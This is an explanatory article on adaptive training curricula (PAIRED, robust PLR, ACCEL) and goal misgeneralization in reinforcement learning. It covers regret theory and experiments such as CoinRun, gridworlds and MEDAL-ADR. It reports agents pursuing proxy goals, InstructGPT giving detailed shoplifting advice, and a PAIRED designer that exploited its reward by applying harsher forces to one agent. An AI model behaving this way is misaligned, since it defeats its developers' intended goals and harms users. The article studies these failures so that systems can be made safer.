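# Unsupervised environment design and goal misgeneralization: can adaptive training curricula make agents safer?

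## Choosing training environments by regret: how PAIRED works

In unsupervised environment design, an automatic process chooses the situations an AI agent trains in and keeps changing them as the agent learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea along with PAIRED, an algorithm that searches for situations where the agent's regret is highest, meaning that it falls furthest short of what was achievable. The aim was to make agents competent in unfamiliar environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which Dennis also co-wrote, argued that training agents to reduce this regret also helps against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

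### What to train on

PAIRED is a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes some of its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward arriving $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

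In the 2020 maze experiments, the agent trained on a grid with 169 free tiles, on which stood the agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent saw only a patch of five by five tiles at a time. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls one particular configuration of an environment a level, such as a maze with every object in place. The level space is the set of all levels that the designer, meaning whatever process chooses them, can build. Developers only have to specify what may vary, which is far less work than listing every case that matters, but the resulting set is enormous. With exactly 50 blocks, the grid allows more than $10^{47}$ different levels, and an agent will train in a tiny fraction of them.

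The standard approach is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, regardless of what the agent has learned so far. It has had successes in robotics, but it rarely produces structured levels. If blocks are placed at random, the agent can usually weave between them, and long walls with a single gap hardly ever appear. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, describe an agent that had trained on many random layouts and then could not find the goal in a plain four-room floor plan, because it had not learned to walk around walls. Random draws can produce such a floor plan, but they almost never do.

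Training a second system to build levels where the agent scores poorly is an overcorrection, because the surest way to lower the agent's score is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it tries and learns nothing.

### Regret, and three rules for choosing a policy

Regret avoids the problem by comparing the agent's return with the best return achievable in the same level. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$,

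$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy in that level and the maximum runs over all available policies. An agent that scores zero in a walled-off maze has no regret, because no policy could have done better. An agent that scores zero with the goal in plain reach has a lot.

Dennis and colleagues noticed that picking training levels is close to an old problem in decision theory: how to choose an action when one has no idea how likely the possible states of the world are. Domain randomization, in its uniform form, corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all the possibilities as equally likely and takes the best average. Training against the most damaging levels corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which takes the policy whose worst return is highest. (The 2020 paper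 calls this kind of training "minimax", an unlucky name next to the third rule.) PAIRED aims at Leonard Savage's rule of minimax regret, which takes the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose training draws level A 98% of the time and levels B and C 1% each, C has no solution, and only two policies are available.

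| | Return in A | Return in B | Return in C | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Policy 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.1 |

Policy 1 has the higher average return. B is so rare that failing there completely lowers policy 1's average by only 0.008 points. Maximin ties the two policies because both earn 0 in C, and one level where no policy can earn more than 0 is enough to cause such a tie. The best achievable returns are 1 in A, 0.8 in B and 0 in C, so policy 1's maximum regret is 0.8, in B, and policy 2's is 0.1, in A. Minimax regret therefore picks policy 2.

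Whether that is the better choice depends on what the agent will meet later. If deployment also consists of 98% A, policy 1 gets more reward on average, and minimax regret gives up a noticeable amount of reward to protect against a rare case. The rule ignores the probabilities, which is a drawback for developers who know the true frequencies but makes it attractive to those who don't.

Dennis and colleagues also give a formal argument for the rule. Suppose that every return counts as either a success or a failure, that the gap between the two ranges is wider than either range, and that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. They prove that minimax regret then picks a policy that also succeeds in every such level. This is because the policy that succeeds wherever possible always has regret smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least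 as large as the gap there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

The other two rules lack this property. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a steady policy earns 75 in each of five levels, while each of five rivals earns 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Under uniform sampling, every rival averages 80 and beats the steady policy, which never fails. With any other sampling frequencies, at least one rival still averages 80 or more. By worst-case regret, the steady policy wins with 25, compared with 100 for each rival. Maximin ranks a policy that earns 0 in both of two levels above one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second.

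### The algorithm, step by step

Computing regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return, which nobody knows in most interesting environments because it is hard to find the policy that earns it. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) uses a second learning agent in place of the best policy. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to end up with, and the second agent, the antagonist, learns alongside it in the same levels. The designer, which the paper calls the adversary, is a third neural network that builds the mazes by placing objects.

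1. The designer places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one block at each of 50 further steps. A block that lands on an occupied tile has no effect, so sparser mazes are possible too.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best attempt made the signal less noisy.
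4. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three update their policies.

The fourth step differed between experiments. In the runs used to track how complex the mazes became, the two agents trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the designer trained on regret. In the runs used for the transfer tests, all three trained on regret.

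The designer gets no reward for walling off the goal, because neither agent can then reach it, so both score 0 and the difference is 0. It also gets no reward for a maze that both agents solve equally well. To get a reward, it has to build a maze in which the antagonist does well and the protagonist does worse.

Among mazes of that kind, the easiest can give the designer the highest reward. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of an episode of at most $T$ steps earns $1-0.9\,M/T$, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. With $T=250$, an antagonist scores 0.964 if it needs 10 steps to reach a nearby goal and 0.64 if it needs 100 steps to reach a distant one. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the designer earns more from the one with the nearby goal. Once the protagonist has learned to reach nearby goals, the designer no longer earns reward from those mazes and has to build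 slightly harder ones. This produces a curriculum without anyone having to define "hard".

The argument requires a bonus for speed and a strong antagonist. Jaques and Dennis present it for a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores zero everywhere. With two mediocre learners, the regret estimate is rougher and can't distinguish a maze that neither learner solves from a maze with no solution.

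### What the theorem promises

The theory behind PAIRED describes what happens if this contest reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is then a minimax-regret policy, provided that the antagonist and the designer also *jointly* play a best response to the protagonist. This means that no combined change of level and antagonist policy would raise the regret. Under this condition, they can treat the designer and antagonist as one player. The result then follows from the classical minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss.

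The joint condition matters because the agents can otherwise get stuck. Suppose the antagonist cannot cope with long corridors. The designer gains nothing by building one, since both agents would fail there, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to handle them, since none ever appear. All three agents may therefore stay in equilibrium while the protagonist remains helpless in long corridors. Without coordination, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor. A follow-up on web navigation, *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), points out that PAIRED then minimizes regret only relative to the antagonist, and that if the antagonist gets stuck, the designer can no longer train the protagonist. There is also some experimental support for the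 condition's importance. When Dennis and colleagues tried versions with no fixed antagonist, such as one that gave the role to whichever agent was currently doing better, the agents learned to solve less complex mazes and transferred less well than under ordinary PAIRED.

The 2020 paper acknowledges that training may not reach the equilibrium, because learning among several agents may not converge. Jiang and colleagues give the same warning about a related guarantee of their own. The designer and antagonist can also cooperate too closely. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to use PAIRED on a robotics task in which the designer changed the resistance of a robot's joints during the episode. The designer appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished the two, though the agents may have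 revealed their identities by drifting into different parts of the environment. The gap in their scores no longer measured what the protagonist had yet to learn, and training failed.

### The 2020 experiments and what came after

In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with maximin training, which used the same designer but no antagonist. They trained five agents per method from different random seeds, then tested each agent ten times in each of six layouts it had not trained on. Two of these just had an unusual number of blocks, and one was the simple Four Rooms plan. The other three, called 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were built by hand to require long detours.

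In the easy layouts the methods mostly did well. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for maximin training and 0% for domain randomization. In Maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each percentage comes from only fifty trials across five agents, so 18% is nine successes and the exact numbers deserve little weight. The authors had also chosen their settings with the help of validation layouts that included a different maze and a different labyrinth. But they searched the settings shared across methods equally, and these caveats don't easily explain why domain randomization never reached the goal in either layout. The result also fits the training record, in which PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few blocks and grew longer over time, while the mazes that the other agents could solve stayed short.

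A second test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with each level defined as a sequence of extra torques on its joints. The designer saw only the time step, and both agents received the same torques, so it could not favour one agent as it had in the failed robotics attempt. Over the first 300 iterations, the limit on the torques rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. At the full limit, the maximin designer made the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and its agents performed better when the test changed the robot's mass and the friction.

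Other algorithms soon outperformed PAIRED. Within a year, Jiang and colleagues showed that training can work without a learned designer if levels are generated at random and those with the highest estimated regret are kept and replayed. In the mazes, their methods, including robust PLR, needed well under 250 million training steps to beat the published results PAIRED had reached after three billion. Later methods such as ACCEL added small edits to the stored levels.

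Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, investigated why PAIRED did worse than its theory would suggest. The designer receives no reward until it has laid out a complete level, so it gets little information about which placements mattered. It also tends to settle on a narrow set of layouts too early. In a car-racing task, the designer found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and kept producing them. After five million steps the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks, although the antagonist had learned from the same tracks with the same algorithm. With fixes such as having the protagonist imitate the antagonist, PAIRED matched or exceeded its competitors of the time.

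Recent results for learned designers like PAIRED's are mixed at best. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested a designer trained, like PAIRED's, to lay out the whole maze in advance. In the standard mazes, it performed substantially worse than every other method they tried, including domain randomization. A designer that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores did about as well as replay in those mazes, and better than replay in larger mazes with keys and locked doors.

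Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen training schemes on five simulated four-legged robots. Plain PAIRED was among the statistically best methods on only one robot, Spot, where all fourteen scored within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the main set of random terrain. One of the repaired versions had the best score on Spot's unfamiliar terrain, 23.2%, but almost never succeeded on another robot, the Go2. Domain randomization over the full range of terrain was never among the best methods. Schemes that simply trained on easy terrain, with no adaptive selection, were often among the best on the random test levels. The choice of levels clearly matters on these robots, but the benchmark does not show that regret is a better way to choose them than the alternatives.

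### What the 2020 paper claimed for safety

Dennis and colleagues discussed safety in a closing statement on the wider impact of their work. They wrote that many risks of AI systems come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its developers had not considered. Automatically generating challenging environments could help by "hopefully detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings". This claim is about coverage, since a designer that searches for weaknesses may find a case that nobody on the team thought of.

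The experiments measured only capability, meaning whether an agent could find its way to the goal in a maze it had not seen before. An agent that failed in Labyrinth got lost or ran out of time. No test layout separated the intended goal from another target that had accompanied it in training, so the success rates don't show which of the two an agent had learned to pursue.

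## How agents learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, a simple video game, to test which goal an agent had learned. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

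The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for collecting coins. But in the training levels, going for the coin and going right are the same behaviour and earn the same points, so the reward does not favour either goal. Going right is a proxy goal, which means it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralization when an agent enters a changed environment and earns little of the reward it trained on, yet still acts capably, as if it were optimizing a different reward. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. It may come from a goal-directed agent optimizing some reward function $R$, or from a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to observations that has no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation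 is an average over all reward functions or all devices, weighted by prior plausibility $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The researchers tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in games like CoinRun researchers judge misgeneralization by watching what the agent does.

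*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally. One of the paper's examples involves no reinforcement learning. Shah et al. gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about. Given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

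The two definitions give different results for an agent that could not have pursued the intended goal. Suppose the coin is missing from the image a CoinRun agent receives. The agent may still run capably to the right and score badly, which meets the first definition. Under the second, this is a capability failure, because no quick tuning will teach the agent to find something it cannot see. Taken literally, the first definition even covers an agent that heads for the coin and keeps dying on the way, since that agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. The second definition is closer to what people worry about, but it depends on a notion of "quick tuning" that Shah and colleagues call provisional.

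Both groups distinguish goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward. An agent with a faulty reward scores highly on it by doing something the developers did not want, whereas an agent whose goal misgeneralizes scores badly on the reward it trained on, so correcting the reward would not help. In practice, it can be hard to tell which has happened. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspect that it trained mostly on innocent questions and learned the goal of being informative regardless of harm. But they leave open whether the feedback was at fault instead, because the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers.

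### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in several mazes. In one, the agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. In another, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Training did not distinguish between colour and shape, and whether the choice was a mistake depends on which one the developers intended.

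The proxy can also be something the agent needs to earn the reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was short of keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the edge of the screen.

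It is a simplification to say that an agent has learned a single goal. The CoinRun agent had a policy that picked actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall it kept moving right, away from the positions the critic rated highest. The critic's estimates were therefore a misleading guide to where the agent would go.

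Raw scores can also overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In a replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the trained *CoinRun* agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a policy that only ever moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. Most of the coins the agent got were in its path as it moved right, and a little skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the rest.

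### Which kind of variety helps

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust capabilities, because otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of actions and fails when anything changes. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward. These conditions do not guarantee the failure, which also depends heavily on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others. The researchers expect proxies to have an advantage when they rely on simpler features or are rewarded more often than the intended goal.

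So varied training helps to create the problem, because it gives the agent the skills it then uses to pursue the wrong goal. It can also fix the problem, but only if it varies the features that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, and it still ran past the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of nearly 100 million levels. As long as the coin stayed at the end, their agent did about as well in test levels with an invisible coin as with a visible one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found the same failure under domain randomization in grid worlds.

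When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level, at intervals of a tenth of the level's length. Their agent then found coins anywhere, including far to the left of any it had trained on.

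The wrong goal was harder to train away in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

A plausible explanation is that following the proxy goal loses more reward in some games than in others. An agent that runs past the coin and stays at the end wall earns 0 points instead of 10 in that level. An agent that heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away makes at most a short detour. Neither group tested this explanation, and the games differ in other ways, but it fits all three results. It helps to train on distinguishing levels, in which even an agent that pursues the proxy goal optimally can do badly on the intended goal. If the coin is always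 at the end, even a million new layouts include no such levels.

The agent may not need reward in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward, and used an algorithm to extract two candidate goals from what the agent saw. A person picked the right one, and after further training on that goal the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A company owns the algorithm and has not published it, so it is hard to say how far the method would extend. Still, the person could only make this choice because the agent had seen levels in which the two goals differed.

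### New situations that the agent brings about

In the experiments so far, the researchers changed the environment, but Shah and colleagues also built two cases in which the agent's own success changes it.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys a monster on contact. Shields earn no points and are useless once the monsters are gone. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes can do well by always preferring shields. In 200-step test episodes, this agent destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent with a pure preference for shields would have, so it had learned something between that preference and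 the intended goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Both kinds of agent started from the same kinds of grid, but the 100-step agents regularly lasted long enough to see a grid without monsters. Anyone who selects training levels by their starting layout could easily overlook this difference.

In Tree Gridworld, an agent chops trees for reward in a world that never resets. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. The probability that a new tree appears at each step falls from about 0.29 with nine trees standing to 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. At first the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster always increases its reward. As it improves, it cuts down all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world it runs in, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some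 standing. In versions where trees can't grow back once all are gone, the agent never recovers.

Shah and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing "chop as fast as possible" instead of "chop sustainably" when its reward first peaks. Until then, the same improvements had served both goals. This is the least clear of their cases, because an agent with hardly any experience of scarce trees may be unable to manage them, which would be a failure of capability under their own definition. The practical difficulty is the same either way, because the agent's growing skill produced the situation it was unprepared for.

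### MEDAL-ADR: an adaptive curriculum with a partner that was always right

All these environments were built to show the failure, but Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind developed the agent MEDAL-ADR to learn from a demonstration on the spot (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. A scripted bot that knows the order walks the route but disappears from view now and then, so the agent benefits from following it and remembering the route.

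Shah and colleagues heard from one of the developers that this agent had a problem, so they paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. It received its past reward as an input, so it had the information that something was wrong. When Shah's team instead flipped its view upside down, it just got stuck near one edge of the map, a capability failure that lost much less reward. The developers had also seen the agent copy a wrong route and keep walking it after the bot had gone. The misleading bots were deliberate tests, but nobody had designed the training to produce this result.

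The agent had trained for more than 300 hours on a curriculum that adapted to it. Automatic domain randomization, the "ADR" in the agent's name, starts with a narrow range for each feature of the environment and widens it as the agent copes. Here it controlled seven features: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of bumps in the ground, the speed of the bot, and how often the bot appeared or disappeared. It never varied whether the bot's route was correct. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), calls the result "unsurprising since the agent has only encountered near-perfect experts in training" and suggests training with a variety of partners, including ones with different objectives.

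The measure that steered the curriculum made matters worse, or at least did nothing to help. ADR widened a range when the following number rose above 0.85 at the edge of the range and narrowed it when the number fell below 0.75:

$$\text{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

$E$ is the bot's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. The metric is about 0 for an agent that ignores the bot, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and about 1 for one that follows and remembers. In an early run without ADR, in a small flat world, the agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without the bot, at which point the metric fell back towards 0. The developers wanted to study imitation,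 so they used ADR to keep the tasks at a level where copying the bot remained the better strategy.

Suppose the developers had added misleading bots and kept this measure. If a bot scores −10, and an agent scores 0 alone but −10 with the bot, even after the bot leaves, then $\text{CT}=1$, a perfect result. An agent that learned to ignore the bot and explore would get $\text{CT}=0$, and ADR would tend to narrow the range. The developers designed the measure for competent bots, so this example is not a criticism of their study, but it shows that a curriculum can adapt constantly and still favour the proxy.

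In such a task, an agent that explores can find the right order and earn points, while one that follows the misleading bot keeps losing them, so the follower's regret is high. A designer looking for high regret would have reason to keep choosing this task until the agent stopped following the bot. But it could do so only if the levels it could build included misleading bots. In the actual training environment every bot was right, so no method of choosing among those levels would have exposed the problem.

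### How much these examples can tell

Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training but doubt that anyone can foresee every kind of variation that will matter. They note that developers often miss important variation even in image classification. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. CoinRun, by contrast, is easy to fix because everyone who has read about it knows that training should vary the coin's position.

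They also warn that most of their examples were chosen to display the failure, so they give little evidence of how common it is. They would like researchers to take features that stay fixed in training, vary them at test time and count how often the agent pursues the wrong goal. They also leave it to such work to find out whether larger models do better or worse.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting which goal an agent will pursue. It studies agents trained on one goal object, or on two in succession, and examines what can be predicted from their training history about their behaviour in unfamiliar environments. The setting is deliberately simple, which makes the training history easy to control but gives no estimate of how often deployed systems pursue the wrong goal.

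## Does minimax-regret training prevent goal misgeneralization?

An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in any level where the coin lies elsewhere, because a better policy would have collected it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores the intended goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so a designer that looks for high regret will choose those levels, even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy is. Once the agent trains in them, it can no longer do well by following the proxy goal and has to learn the intended goal to improve.

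The regret a proxy causes depends on how much reward the agent loses by pursuing it. In the simplest of the paper's mazes, a mouse that reaches the cheese after $d$ steps earns $0.999^{d-1}$. If the cheese is 20 steps away, a mouse that never reaches it has a regret of 0.98, while one that takes a ten-step detour has a regret of only about 0.01. A designer searching for high-regret mazes should therefore find those where the mouse goes to the wrong place long before those where it is only slow.

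### The two theorems

The theorems depend on a precise definition of "distinguishing". Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for $\tilde R$ on that level is also optimal for $R$. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy optimal for $\tilde R$ on that level falls more than $C$ short of the best return on $R$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

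Training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorems allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training, and training stops within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the best average return. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in 99.5% of levels and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.005 and training could stop there. But if the designer picks only distinguishing levels, the same policy's regret can reach 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

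The first theorem generalizes the first half of this example. Write $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ on the intended goal over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

and

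$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level. In training it loses at most $\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0=\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, which is more than $\beta C$ on average.

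This shows the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. Policies that pursue the intended goal also come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Which kind of policy training finds depends on inductive biases, which the theorem does not model.

The second theorem concerns policies whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. For every such policy and every distribution $\Lambda$ over the level space,

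$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment.

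This proof does not refer to the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution must satisfy the minimax-regret condition. But the theorem's assumption is very close to its conclusion, because a policy with low regret in every level already does well in every level. The open question is whether training can produce such a policy.

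A tolerance of 0.01 is also harder to reach for worst-case regret than for average return. An agent within 0.01 of the best *average* return can still fail badly on rare levels, whereas an agent within 0.01 of the smallest *worst-case* regret cannot fail seriously on any level. If the designer is imperfect but always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the maximum, the bound on the shortfall grows to $\varepsilon+\eta$. A designer that never finds the distinguishing levels may have an $\eta$ close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

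The theorem also limits how much return the agent loses without restricting what the agent pursues. A mouse that still likes to pass through the corner satisfies this limit as long as its detours reduce its return by less than $\varepsilon$.

### Designers, estimates and tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two designers that keep a store of 4,096 levels. Robust PLR, one of these designers, sometimes draws new random levels, estimates the agent's regret in them and stores those with the highest estimates, without training the agent on them. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. It can only replay levels it has already drawn at random.

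ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training. It keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall, or move the mouse's starting point, a key or a chest. These edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make many variants of a distinguishing level already in the store.

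Both designers need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. One subtracts the agent's current average return from the best return it has ever had in the level. The other replaces that best return with the exact optimum from a solver. In the task where a mouse looks for cheese, the solver only has to find the shortest path. In the task with keys and chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the second estimate represents better estimation methods than developers have today.

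All three tasks take place in mazes of 13 by 13 tiles, which the agent sees in full.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
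| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. In a few of the "distinguishing" levels, for instance, walls cut off the cheese, so no policy can do better than any other. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random draw from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels.

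### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomization failed when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and less than about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so incompetence alone doesn't explain these failures.

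The regret-based designers mostly did better than domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner, both performed well with either regret estimate when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations performed well at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, the paper's settings imply that about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million random levels drawn during a run in the cheese tasks were distinguishing. Domain randomization would draw about as many, but it would use each one in a single batch of 256 and then discard it. ACCEL could keep them and fill its store with variants.

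The researchers also measured which levels the designers chose. Distinguishing levels appeared more often in training than in the random draw, except with the estimated regret in Keys and Chests. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the test scores do, since the agents could have improved for some other reason.

Extra computation does not explain the advantage either. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run in the cheese tasks because they have to try out levels before choosing them. But extending domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion gradually stopped the agent from misgeneralizing at a share of 0.1% and helped little at lower shares, where most regret-based methods had done better within 200 million steps. The gain at 0.1% fits the first theorem, since longer training shrinks the tolerance.

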